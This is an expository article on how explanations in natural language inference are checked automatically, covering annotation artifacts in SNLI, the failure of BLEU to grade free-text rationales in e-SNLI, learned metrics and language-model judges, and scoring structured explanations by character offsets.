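# Checking explanations automatically in natural language inference: proof trees and free-text rationales

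## What an explanation of an inference is, and what it means to check one

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one piece of text bears on the truth of another. A system receives a premise, usually a sentence or two, and a hypothesis, usually a single sentence, and chooses one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis is true if the premise is true, *contradiction* means that the hypothesis is false if the premise is true, and *neutral* means that the premise leaves the matter open. Since 2005, researchers have used the task, first called recognising textual entailment, to test whether programs can reason with ordinary language. In some versions, the system must also explain its choice. A program can grade the label by checking it against an answer key. Grading the explanation is much harder because many explanations of the same answer may be correct.

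Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) illustrate the three labels in the instructions they gave to the paid online workers who wrote the SNLI corpus, a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each worker read the caption of a photograph, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and wrote three more captions. One had to be definitely true ("There are animals outdoors", entailment), one possibly true ("Some puppies are running to catch a stick", neutral) and one definitely false ("The pets are sitting on a couch", contradiction). "Definitely" is looser here than in logic. The workers drew on what they knew about the world, and they assumed that both captions described the same scene. Without that assumption, hardly any two sentences would contradict each other. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A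 boat sank in the Atlantic" can both be true if they describe different boats. People still mostly agreed on the labels. When four more workers labelled about a tenth of the pairs, at least three of the five labels matched in 98% of cases, and all five in 58%.

### Why a correct label is weak evidence of reasoning

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that a system can do better than chance without receiving the premise, even though whether a hypothesis such as "There are animals outdoors" follows depends entirely on the premise. They trained a simple classifier, which treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and word pairs, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test labels right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It reached 53.9% and 52.3% on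 the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later corpus that covers many genres of text.

This comes from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. A worker who needs a false caption quickly will use "nobody" or "no", or say that the people in the photograph are sleeping, which rules out almost anything else they might be doing. For true captions, workers tend to replace "dog" with "animal" and "beach" with "outdoors". For neutral ones, they tend to add a purpose or an adjective that the premise does not mention. The instructions probably made this worse, because their sample answer for entailment contained "animals" and "outdoors".

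Gururangan and colleagues then split the test pairs by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled them correctly. The best of three strong NLI models of the time scored 93.4% on the pairs the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. They took this as a sign that such models rely heavily on the cues, though some of the gap may only mean that pairs without a cue are harder for anyone. The labels cannot show how much the models rely on cues, because a model gives the same label, "contradiction", whether it inferred it from both sentences or only from the word "nobody".

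The shortcut's usefulness varies with the dataset. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to three language models instead of human workers, and the cues became stronger. GPT-4, for example, used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. A classifier that received only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. By contrast, on *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, two language models that received only the hypothesis scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

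Current language models do not need the shortcut, but an ordinary benchmark score does not show whether they used it. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from the test pairs, which leaves a human reader little basis for choosing a label. Systems that answered without first reasoning at length still kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI, much of which therefore does not require drawing the inference. They kept only 14–29% on ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool strong models. Yet all eight language models can draw the inference, since they chose the right label 93–98% of the time on 148 new pairs that avoid the best-known cues and have their text intact.

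A correct explanation is harder to produce by a lucky guess than a correct label. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) added written explanations to SNLI and trained two networks on the hypotheses alone, one to predict labels and the other to produce explanations. On the first 100 test pairs, 66 labels were correct, as were about 7 explanations, which the researchers graded by hand. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how much harder explanations are to guess, because networks of that period wrote poorly even when given both sentences. A network that received both sentences labelled 80 of the same pairs correctly and explained about 28 correctly. Removing the premise therefore reduced the number of correct labels by about a sixth and the number of correct explanations by about three quarters. The sample is small, but a larger drop for explanations is what one would hope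 to see.

### One inference in four formats

An explanation of an inference gives the reason a pair of sentences has its label. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of explanations and identifies three broad types: highlights, free text and structured explanations. Structured explanations vary considerably, and the two kinds relevant here are lists of lexical relations and proof trees. An example from *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (Abzianidze, 2023) can illustrate all of these formats. The premise is "Many birds hover high", the hypothesis is "Few birds fly", and the label is contradiction.

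A *free-text rationale* explains the label in ordinary prose. One person might write, "Hovering is a kind of flying, so if many birds hover, many birds fly, and then it is not just a few." Another might write, "With that many up there, flying birds can't be rare." Both are acceptable, though they share very few words. Camburu and colleagues chose prose because anyone can read it and annotators can write it without first learning a formal language. Prose can also bring in knowledge that neither sentence of the pair contains. When one sentence has a dog running on a track and the other has him running around his yard, the e-SNLI explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard.

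*Highlights* mark the words that matter. Here they would be "many" and "hover" in the premise and "few" and "fly" in the hypothesis. A good set of highlights is short, but enough for someone to predict the label from those words alone. Highlights do not show which words are paired with each other or how they are related.

A *list of lexical relations* supplies that connection. A lexical relation holds between two words or short phrases, and Abzianidze gives two for this pair:

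- hover ⊑ fly (whatever hovers, flies)
- many | few (the two exclude each other)

The list omits how the relations combine with the rest of the sentence. For example, if many birds hover, then many birds fly, but if few birds hover, nothing follows about how many fly, even though the relation between "hover" and "fly" is the same.

A *proof tree* includes the combination as well. The kind that Abzianidze uses, the tableau, searches for a situation in which the proposed label would be wrong. To prove a contradiction it therefore begins by supposing that both sentences are true. In outline:

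```
Many birds hover high.   (suppose true)
Few birds fly.           (suppose true)
 |
 |-- Something hovers but does not fly.
 |      impossible, because hover ⊑ fly
 |
 |-- Many birds fly, and few birds fly.
        impossible, because many | few
```

The branches cover the ways the two sentences could both be true. Each branch ends in an impossibility, so the sentences contradict each other. Both lexical relations reappear in the tree, attached to the steps that depend on them.

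### What a check can establish

Checking one of these explanations can mean testing whether it agrees with an explanation that experts have already accepted, whether it proves the label, or whether it reflects what the model did to reach the label. An explanation can pass one of these checks and fail another, and much of the confusion about explanation scores comes from treating the result of one check as the result of another.

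*Reference matching* compares the explanation with a reference stored in the dataset. It takes little effort and is repeatable, but any errors or arbitrary choices in the reference affect the result. For example, "A man is running outdoors" contradicts "A man is sleeping indoors" because running excludes sleeping and because outdoors excludes indoors, and either reason is enough. Camburu and colleagues therefore accepted an explanation of a contradiction if it stated at least one valid reason. If the reference gives only the first reason and the system gives only the second, the comparison will find no agreement even though both explanations are correct.

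Whether an explanation proves the label depends on what follows from it. *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (2021) applies this test to the human explanations used as references, treating each one as a set of premises and measuring how far the expected answer follows from them. The test also needs the original pair of sentences, because the same explanation can support opposite labels. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person". Given the premise "A woman is in the park", this explanation helps both to show that a person is in the park and to refute the claim that there is no person in the park. In *proof checking*, the strict form of the test, a program examines each step and accepts it only if it follows by an allowed rule. This requires no reference explanation, but someone must still decide which rules and lexical relations to allow.

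*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose a model labels the bird sentences a contradiction because of some cue in the hypothesis, and a separate component, trained on human explanations, then produces the two correct lexical relations. The list matches the reference, and a valid proof can use it, but it does not reflect how the model chose the label. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who trusts a prediction of reoffending because of a convincing explanation, unaware that it is unfaithful. They also argue that comparing explanations with human references cannot measure faithfulness. When a model answers wrongly, a faithful explanation should expose the bad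 reasoning, but comparison with a good human explanation would score it poorly for that.

Abzianidze expects that teaching a model to explain its labels will constrain how it decides and keep it from learning irrelevant regularities. This may be true, but a match between the model's explanations and reference explanations is not evidence for it, because such a match does not show how the model reached its labels.

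### Precision, recall, F-score and exact match

When an explanation consists of separate parts, such as lexical relations, reference matching comes down to counting. *Precision* is the share of the system's parts that also occur in the reference. *Recall* is the share of the reference's parts that the system found. The *F-score* is their harmonic mean:

- precision = shared parts / all parts in the system's explanation
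- recall = shared parts / all parts in the reference
- F-score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reference for the bird sentences has two parts, hover ⊑ fly and many | few. If a system returns hover ⊑ fly, bird ⊑ animal and high | low, one of its three parts matches the reference, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and the F-score, their harmonic mean, is 0.4. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a system can't score well by listing every possible relation. Such a list would have perfect recall, but its precision and F-score would be close to zero.

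*Exact match* is 1 if the explanation is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. A system that returned both correct relations and added bird ⊑ animal would have an F-score of 0.8 and an exact match of 0. Exact match is appropriate when one wrong part makes the whole explanation wrong, and Abzianidze reports that some earlier datasets of proofs over simple facts and rules use it. For lists of lexical relations, Abzianidze recommends the F-score. But if the reference is empty, computing recall would require dividing by zero. This happens with "Not all birds fly", which entails "Some bird does not fly" without any lexical relation. Abzianidze suggests either giving such pairs an empty explanation or leaving them out, and keeping them requires a convention for scoring the empty case.

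To count shared parts, a program must recognise when two parts are the same. Abzianidze claims that the wording of a prose explanation for an NLI problem can vary too much for a program to compare it reliably with a reference, so accurate automatic grading has to give up free text. In a structured explanation, each word or phrase can be identified by its character offsets, the positions where it starts and ends in the premise or hypothesis, and a program can compare these without judging what the words mean.

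## Why comparing wordings fails to grade free-text rationales

Researchers can test Abzianidze's claim that prose explanations vary too much for automatic grading by comparing an automatic score with the judgments of people who have read the same explanations. A usable score should rank systems as people do and give competent human explanations a clearly higher value than a mediocre system's output. A score that only ranks systems correctly may help someone choose between two similar systems, but its value does not indicate how good either system's explanations are.

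### How BLEU works

Most work on free-text rationales for NLI has used BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. BLEU measures how many short runs of words a candidate text shares with one or more reference texts. For each run length from one word to four, a program computes the candidate's precision, treating each run as one part. A run counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so a candidate gains nothing by repeating a common word. The program then combines the four precisions, p₁ to p₄, and lowers the result if the candidate is too short:

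- BLEU = penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)
- penalty = 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − reference length / candidate length) otherwise

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. The penalty is there because a candidate of a few safe words could otherwise have perfect precision.

An example from Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020), in *LIREx*, a paper on generating explanations for NLI, shows what this does to a rationale. The premise is "A man wearing a red uniform and helmet stands on his motorbike", the hypothesis is "A man sitting in a car", and the label is contradiction. One correct explanation is "A man cannot be both standing and sitting." Another is "A motorbike is not a car." Suppose the dataset stores the explanation about standing as its reference, and one system returns the explanation about the motorbike while another returns the false sentence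 "A man can be both standing and sitting." Leaving punctuation and capitals aside, the calculation is:

| Run length | "A motorbike is not a car" (correct) | "A man can be both standing and sitting" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 1/6 | 7/8 |
| 2 words | 0/5 | 5/7 |
| 3 words | 0/4 | 3/6 |
| 4 words | 0/3 | 2/5 |
| BLEU | 0 | 59 |

The two correct explanations share only the word "a". The false explanation differs from the reference by a single word, the one that carries the negation.

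This example is harsher than normal use. BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, so one sentence with a misleading score has little effect on the total. If such errors affected every system equally, the totals could still rank the systems correctly, but that has to be checked against data.

### Human and machine explanations in e-SNLI

The data come from e-SNLI, for which Camburu and colleagues showed paid online workers a pair of sentences with its label and asked why the label held. Each worker first highlighted the words that mattered, then wrote an explanation using at least half of them in the same spelling. Workers had to highlight at least one word in each sentence of a contradiction, but could highlight words only in the hypothesis of a neutral pair, because the premise leaves something in the hypothesis open. Software in the browser rejected explanations of fewer than three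 words, copies of either sentence, and explanations made up only of highlighted words. The 6,325 workers wrote one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair.

Some workers got around the checks by filling in a template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which fits any neutral pair without explaining it. Camburu and colleagues searched for such templates, found them in 11% of the explanations, and had those explanations rewritten. They also graded 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment, the hardest label. Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), describes the marking rule more fully. An explanation of an entailment must justify every part of the hypothesis that needs justification, and earns k/n of a mark if it gives only k of the n required reasons.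 For a neutral or contradictory pair, one good reason earns the full mark.

Because each test pair had three explanations, Camburu and colleagues could score people in the same way as machines. They used the first two explanations as references and computed a BLEU score of 22.51 for the third. They then scored three networks against the same two references and graded the networks' explanations of the first 100 test pairs by hand. One network chose a label and then wrote an explanation for it. The other two wrote the explanation first, and a separate network derived the label from it. One of these two had attention, which let it access the individual words of both sentences at every step of its writing.

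| Who or what wrote the explanations | BLEU | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Network, label first | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Network, explanation first | 24.14 | 49.8% |
| Network, explanation first, with attention | 27.58 | 64.27% |
| Human workers | 22.51 | about 90% |

The networks' percentages cover only the pairs each network labelled correctly, and the human figure comes from the separate sample of 1,000. These differences in method are far too small to explain the gap between 35% and 90%.

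BLEU ranks the three networks in the same order as the human graders do, but this is only weak evidence in its favour, since a random ordering of three systems would be right one time in six. It fails badly at telling people from machines. The human workers and the worst network get practically the same BLEU score, and the two better networks score above the workers even though a third to a half of their explanations are wrong. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and relied on their own grading. The previous section's finding that correct explanations are much harder to guess than correct labels also depends on that grading.

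The machines probably score highly because training pushes a network towards the most common wording, which is on average closest to the references. Explanations in e-SNLI have many stock phrases, and a network given only the explanation, without either sentence, could identify its label 96.83% of the time. A system that has learned these phrases will share runs of words with the reference whether or not its reasoning is sound. One network explained a contradiction by stating that a person cannot be looking "at a medical and a book at the same time". Explanations of contradictions typically take this form, but Camburu and colleagues gave this one no marks. Another explanation had one wrong word out of about twenty, describing firemen as "putting out of" a subway station when they were coming out of it. It also got no marks, but the error would hardly have lowered its BLEU score.

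Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, trained a much larger model, with 11 billion parameters, to give a label followed by an explanation. It reached a BLEU of 33.7 on e-SNLI, against 22.5 for people. This time, human raters also favoured the model. Five online raters assessed each of 100 explanations, and the majority accepted 90% of the model's and only 78% of those in the dataset. But BLEU measures closeness to the dataset's explanations, which cannot be why the model's are better, so this agreement does not show that BLEU measures quality. Once a system's explanations are better than the references, further improvement may well make them less similar to the references and lower the system's score. Narang and colleagues thought that the model's high BLEU probably came from learning incidental features of the dataset.

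Narang and colleagues also scored explanations on CoS-E, a dataset of commonsense questions whose reference explanations are much worse. For a question about what Little Sarah thought boys had, the answer is "cooties" and the reference explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". When they wrote their own explanations for some of the questions, these had a BLEU score of 0.51. The model's explanations scored 5.17 because it had trained on explanations like the references.

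BLEU also depends on the software that computes it. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) recalculated the score for the large model's published explanations and got 29.01 instead of 33.7. This difference of 4.7 points is almost as large as the 5.2 points between the worst and the best of the three networks in the table. Comparing BLEU scores from different papers can therefore mislead even when they use the same test set.

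### Paraphrase, choice of reason and amount of detail

Two correct explanations of the same pair can differ for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The contradiction between the man standing on his motorbike and the man sitting in a car again serves as the example, with "A man cannot be both standing and sitting" as the reference explanation.

A paraphrase gives the same reason in different words. "Nobody can stand and sit at once" makes the same point as the reference, but the only word they share is "and", so its BLEU is zero. The e-SNLI instructions required workers to reuse words from the sentences, which should have reduced this variation, but human explanations still reached a BLEU of only 22.51 against each other.

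Explanations that give different reasons differ in content as well as wording. "A motorbike is not a car" does not paraphrase the reference, since someone could believe either sentence and doubt the other. To see that both explain the label, a grader has to check them against the premise and hypothesis, and comparing wordings leaves out that step. Zhao and Vydiswaran object that earlier systems produced a single explanation for each pair and so ignored differences in how people reason. In their own system, one component marks words in the hypothesis, and another writes an explanation based on the marked words. Marking "sitting" leads to the explanation about posture, and marking "car" leads to the one about vehicles. For grading, a dataset could similarly store one reference for each valid reason, but its builders would have to think of all of them.

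An explanation may give more than one reason, and the number it gives affects its score. "A man cannot be both standing and sitting, and a motorbike is not a car" contains the whole reference and adds a second correct reason. The addition lowers the precision for every run length, so BLEU is 48, compared with 59 for the false sentence "A man can be both standing and sitting". An explanation that gives less than the reference also scores lower, because of the penalty for shortness. With three possible reasons, an explanation can include any one, any two or all three, which makes seven possible selections even without differences in wording.

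Whether omitting a reason is a mistake depends on the label. In one contradiction, one sentence describes two women reading medical manuals and the other describes a man eating a sandwich. Camburu and colleagues gave full marks to the explanation "A man is not a woman", although it could instead have contrasted reading with eating. In an entailment, the premise describes three young men in hoods facing a camera, and the hypothesis describes three people wearing hoods and posing for a picture. They gave the explanation that young men are people a third of a mark because it covered only one of the three points that needed support. A score that treats every omission alike will therefore misgrade explanations for at least one label.

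These problems are much smaller in translation. The source sentence fixes what the translation has to convey and in roughly how much detail, so two good translations will usually have the same names, numbers and events in much the same order. They differ mostly in wording, which makes BLEU imperfect for translation too, but using several reference translations can cover part of that variation. In an explanation, the sentence pair and its label fix only the conclusion, and the writer decides which argument to give for it.

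### Metrics that learn from human ratings

A metric that compares meanings instead of words might handle paraphrase. BLEURT, which researchers also use to compare the steps of some proof trees, is a language model trained to predict how people would rate a text against a reference. It can learn that "nobody can stand and sit at once" is close to "a man cannot be both standing and sitting". Schuff and colleagues report that Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) found distinctly higher correlations with human ratings of generated explanations for BLEURT than for BLEU. But BLEURT receives only the candidate and the reference, not the premise and hypothesis, so it has no basis for accepting a different reason that is just as good.

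Schuff and colleagues tested whether BLEURT could replace human raters for NLI explanations. They collected 500 ratings on 100 sentence pairs for each of seven systems and for the dataset's own explanations. The study used 290 online workers, and the researchers discarded the 31% of responses completed in under five minutes. The systems differed by at most 10.17 points of BLEU and 0.31 of BLEURT. Neither gap corresponded to a statistically significant difference in how often people judged the explanations correct, or in their ratings of the labels, the grammar or the use of common sense.

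People did rate one system's explanations as correct significantly more often than those of two others. That system also had higher BLEU and BLEURT scores than those two, so the automatic scores were not completely unrelated to the ratings. But it did not have the highest scores of all the systems, and the other two did not have the lowest.

How much this counts against BLEURT depends on how reliable the raters were. A real difference can fail to reach statistical significance, especially when the ratings are noisy, and there are signs that these were. Raters were less likely to mark the dataset's official labels correct than the labels of any of the systems. SNLI's labels may be poor, many workers may have answered carelessly, or both. The experiment therefore gives good reason not to treat a gain in BLEURT as a gain in explanation quality, but it does not show that BLEURT measures nothing.

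Other learned metrics don't need a reference. TIGERScore, for example, is a language model trained to find errors in a text and subtract between 0.5 and 5 points for each. Such a metric would be valuable for datasets that have no reference explanations, such as MultiNLI. Narang and colleagues had to rely on human raters for that dataset, and the raters accepted 82% of their model's explanations.

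Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, provide a small test of TIGERScore on e-SNLI. They were studying quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, and had people rate explanations from three models, each in four versions. One compressed version of a 32-billion-parameter model got the lowest human ratings of all twelve for both trustworthiness and coherence, yet TIGERScore found fewer errors in its explanations than in those of any other version of the same model. BARTScore, a learned metric that, unlike TIGERScore, uses the human references, ranked it last, as people had. This counts against TIGERScore, but it is a single case, and the automatic scores cover more sentence pairs than the human ratings.

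### Language models as judges

The more common approach now is to give a general-purpose language model the sentence pair and the explanation, and ask it for a verdict. Such a judge can in principle handle paraphrases, unexpected reasons and different amounts of detail, since it has the same information as a human grader. The evidence on how well it does this is mixed and comes from small samples.

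The most direct test on e-SNLI again comes from Wang and colleagues. They had 48 native English speakers each rate 15 explanations on scales from 1 to 5. Three language models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma3-27B, rated explanations of the same sample of sentence pairs. None of the correlations between the models' ratings and the human ratings was statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the models could not replace human evaluation in their setting.

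That conclusion is reasonable for their purpose, but the data are weaker evidence against judges in general than they may seem. The correlations compare average ratings for only twelve versions of the models, and with twelve points a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. The highest were 0.51 for trustworthiness and 0.50 for coherence, which would be respectable if a larger sample confirmed them. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B also gave their lowest average ratings to the version that people rated lowest, which TIGERScore had favoured.

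The judges' generous ratings are a more serious problem. DeepSeek-R1's average ratings for trustworthiness ran from 4.21 to 5.00, while the human averages ran from 2.55 to 3.51. When nearly every explanation gets close to full marks, the ratings do little to separate good explanations from mediocre ones. The judges also disagreed with each other. On trustworthiness, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had a correlation of 0.86, but Gemma3-27B had almost none with either. Wang and colleagues suggest that judges may respond to surface features such as fluency and length when the real differences are subtle. They were subtle here because the explanations came from lightly altered versions of the same models.

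Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, got a better result by asking a judge model narrower questions. The explanations must make two apparently contradictory sentences compatible. For example, "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" seem to conflict until one learns that Cassie fetches coffee for her colleagues. The judge, Gemma-4-31B, answers two ordinary NLI questions instead of rating the explanation: whether the premise and explanation together entail the hypothesis, and whether the explanation contradicts the premise. An explanation succeeds if the first answer is yes and the second is no.

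Two of the researchers graded 104 of these explanations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The judge's kappa with each researcher (0.37 and 0.39) was nearly as high as the researchers' kappa with each other (0.43). On the 79 explanations where the two researchers gave the same verdict, the judge matched it 82.3% of the time. It also rejected almost all of a set of explanations written to look relevant without resolving the contradiction.

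The method does not transfer directly to explanations of labels. In Chan and colleagues' task, the judge initially finds a contradiction, so a change to entailment must come from the explanation. When a premise already entails the hypothesis, the judge will label the pair "entailment" given almost any harmless explanation, even an irrelevant one. A judge of ordinary rationales has to decide whether the explanation gives the reason for the label, and the three NLI labels do not express that. Still, the result suggests that judges do better when the question is precise and belongs to a task on which their accuracy is known. The researchers chose Gemma-4-31B because it had correctly labelled 94.46% of a set of sentence pairs on which at least 80% of 100 human annotators agreed.

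Outside NLI, how well language models agree with human raters also varies by task. Bojić and colleagues found in 2025 that language models could match the consistency of human raters on sentiment and political leaning. Legal reasons were harder to judge. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) had a legal expert assess 30 sets of passages, each meant to show why the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then asked three language models whether the passages were sufficient for that conclusion. The best kappa with the expert was 0.40, but with so few sets the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, from almost no agreement to a great deal. Another model's kappa was −0.03. The passages were extracts from case documents, often broken off in mid-sentence, so they differ a good deal from a one-sentence explanation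 of an everyday scene.

All the judges in these two unfavourable experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may do better. But none of the experiments shows that a judge can grade ordinary e-SNLI explanations as reliably as a careful person. Showing this would require several hundred explanations from clearly different systems, a precise marking rule such as Camburu's, and more than one human grader per explanation.

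### What a fallible reader can do

Abzianidze's claim holds for scores that compare words. It is too strong if it means that no program can grade prose, since a program that agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other can grade it to some degree. But a program needs a learned metric or a language model to interpret free text, and both make mistakes.

Human graders also make mistakes, so they are an imperfect standard for judging automatic grading. Chan and colleagues' two graders disagreed on 25 of 104 explanations. Camburu and colleagues found about 90% of the explanations in their dataset correct, while Narang and colleagues' raters accepted 78%. Differences in sampling and marking rules may explain some of that gap, but a few percentage points can decide which system seems better.

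An unreliable judge is more useful for comparing systems than for checking a single explanation. Suppose that 60% of one system's explanations and 70% of another's are correct, and that a judge gives the right verdict 82% of the time on good and bad explanations alike. It will accept about 56% of the explanations from the weaker system and 63% from the stronger. The gap shrinks from 10 points to about 6, but with enough explanations the order will come out right. Each single verdict still has an 18% chance of being wrong. If the judge instead favours long or fluent explanations, its errors will help some systems more than others. When this produces a wrong ranking, a larger sample will only make that ranking look more certain.

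When a judge reads and grades explanations, its mistakes are also hard to trace. Anyone can see why a BLEU score is wrong by counting the matching words, but there is no rule to inspect when a judge accepts a bad explanation, and any reasons it gives are more free text to grade. A prover can check a rationale's reasoning once it has been translated into logic, but a program, usually a language model, still has to read the prose to translate it.

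## Tying each part of an explanation to character positions

A person or a program must interpret a free-text rationale before grading it. Abzianidze instead proposes that the explainer mark the words that matter and choose the relation between them from a short list. A program can then compare two explanations by comparing their character positions and relation names.

### Two spans and a relation name

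The premise is again "many birds hover high", the hypothesis is "few birds fly", and they contradict each other. Count the characters of each sentence from zero, including spaces, and give each word a start offset, the position of its first character, and an end offset, the position just after its last. In the premise, "many" runs from 0 to 4 and "hover" from 11 to 16. In the hypothesis, "few" runs from 0 to 3 and "fly" from 10 to 13. Because the end offset lies outside the word, subtracting the start from the end gives the word's length. The two lexical relations become two records:

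```
premise 11-16   included in   hypothesis 10-13     (hover, fly)
premise 0-4     excludes      hypothesis 0-3       (many, few)
```

The words in brackets are there for human readers, and the program ignores them.

Two people can explain this contradiction correctly in prose using very few of the same words. In this format, they write the same two records if both have these two relations in mind, because "hover" occurs in only one place and they cannot choose the wording. The order of the records does not matter because the program treats the list as a set.

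However, everyone must count the same way and use exactly the same text. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) also excludes the end offset but counts from one, so its "many" would run from 1 to 5. One of the language models tested in that paper copied "Saint - Gaudens" as "Saint-Gaudens", which is two characters shorter and would shift every later offset by two.

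Language models are also poor at counting characters. When Semin and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B for the character offsets of names of people, places and organisations, it scored 27.7 out of 100. It scored 82.8 when it copied the text and put tags around the names. The remedy is to let a program do the counting. For *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of translation errors, language models tag the text and software works out the offsets.

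### Scoring a list of relations

A record counts as correct only if both spans and the relation name match the reference. Suppose a system correctly records that "hover" is included in "fly", wrongly records that "high" excludes "few", and misses the relation between "many" and "few". One of its two records is correct, so precision is 1/2. It found one of the two reference records, so recall is also 1/2, and the F-score is 0.5.

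This format avoids one of BLEU's problems. In the example of the man standing on his motorbike and the man sitting in a car, the false sentence "A man can be both standing and sitting" scored 59 on BLEU because it differs from the reference by one word. As a record, the false claim would score 0 because it would need a relation name other than "excludes", while a paraphrase of the reference would score 1.

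Character offsets remove differences in wording, but people can still choose different reasons or give more or fewer of them. If the reference contains only the exclusion between "standing" and "sitting", a system that returns only the equally good exclusion between "motorbike" and "car" scores zero. A system that returns both scores 0.67, because the extra one counts as a mistake.

### Exact matching and partial credit

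Now suppose the system marks "hover high" (11 to 21) where the reference has "hover" (11 to 16). Under exact matching, the span is wrong and earns nothing. Semin and colleagues instead give credit for the characters that the two spans share:

- precision = shared characters / characters in the predicted span
- recall = shared characters / characters in the reference span

The prediction has ten characters, including the space, and shares five with the reference. Precision is 0.5, recall is 1, and the F-score is 0.67.

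A third option is to accept a span if its overlap ratio reaches a threshold. *CondRelBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting relations that hold only under certain conditions, calculates this ratio by dividing the number of words two spans share by the number that appear in either. In its synthetic texts, it requires exact matches for the two things being related, but a ratio of only 0.5 for the relation and the condition. For medical abstracts and Reddit posts, where spans are longer and messier, it lowers the threshold to 0.3. The most lenient option is to accept any two spans that share a word. The table applies each policy to "hover high" and to a system that marks the whole premise.

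| Policy | "hover high" for "hover" | Whole premise for "hover" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Character overlap (F-score) | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Shared words, threshold 0.3 | accepted (0.5) | rejected (0.25) |
| At least one shared word | accepted | accepted |

The longer span "hover high" arguably deserves partial credit, because whatever hovers high flies and the relation is therefore true. A score of zero would treat it the same as nonsense. One argument against partial credit is that a single extra word can also make a relation false. Running excludes sleeping, but not "not sleeping". A system that marks "not sleeping" for "sleeping" still gets a character overlap score of 0.8, which is higher than the score for the harmless "hover high".

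People often disagree about boundaries too, and Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) measured how often in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*. Their SpanEx dataset has 7,071 pairs of texts, 3,865 of them from SNLI and the rest from a fact-checking dataset. Three trained annotators saw each pair and its label, then linked spans in one text to spans in the other. They first linked the longest meaningful phrases and then, where possible, the shortest. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", they would link "two women" to "two men" and then "women" to "men".

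On the SNLI pairs, all three annotators marked only 24% of the links between long phrases when the spans had to match exactly, but 65% when one shared word on each side was enough. Much of the disagreement was therefore about where a phrase begins and ends. For the short spans, which average little more than one word, the looser rule raised the figure only from 11% to 20%. Spans this short leave little room for disagreement about boundaries, and the annotators had mostly picked different words. Ray Choudhury and colleagues describe these choices as complementary. Changing the matching rule can't resolve this kind of disagreement, but a dataset could combine the annotators' lists into a fuller reference.

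Lenient matching lowered agreement on the name of the relation. When all three annotators had marked exactly the same spans, agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) of about 0.85. With lenient matching, it fell to around 0.7, which suggests that some of the extra matches paired different links.

The best policy therefore depends on where the reference comes from. If it comes from human annotators, exact matching lowers a system's score for differences that also occur between annotators. Abzianidze would extract the relations from a theorem prover's proofs, and a program divides phrases the same way every time. A system can learn that convention from the training data, which makes exact matching much fairer.

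### What the positions leave open

Applying even a consistent rule for boundaries requires attention to meaning. "Mark the shortest span that carries the relation" works for "hover high", since "high" contributes nothing to the relation. But in Abzianidze's example, mouse ⊑ small animal, "small animal" has to stay together. A mouse is small for an animal, not small in general, so the relation can't be split into one for "small" and another for "animal".

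Offsets distinguish repeated words, which is usually an advantage. *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the premise "A kid in red is playing in a garden" and the hypothesis "A child in red is watching TV in the bedroom". The annotation links "a kid in red" to "a child in red". A system that links "in a garden" to "in the bedroom" also selects an "in" from each sentence, but at a different position from the annotated one, so it gets no credit. The distinction is unwanted in other sentences. If one dog chases another dog, either "dog" shows that there is an animal, but the two choices produce different records. Ray Choudhury and colleagues told their annotators to link every suitable occurrence, including pronouns, which avoids the arbitrary choice but makes the lists longer.

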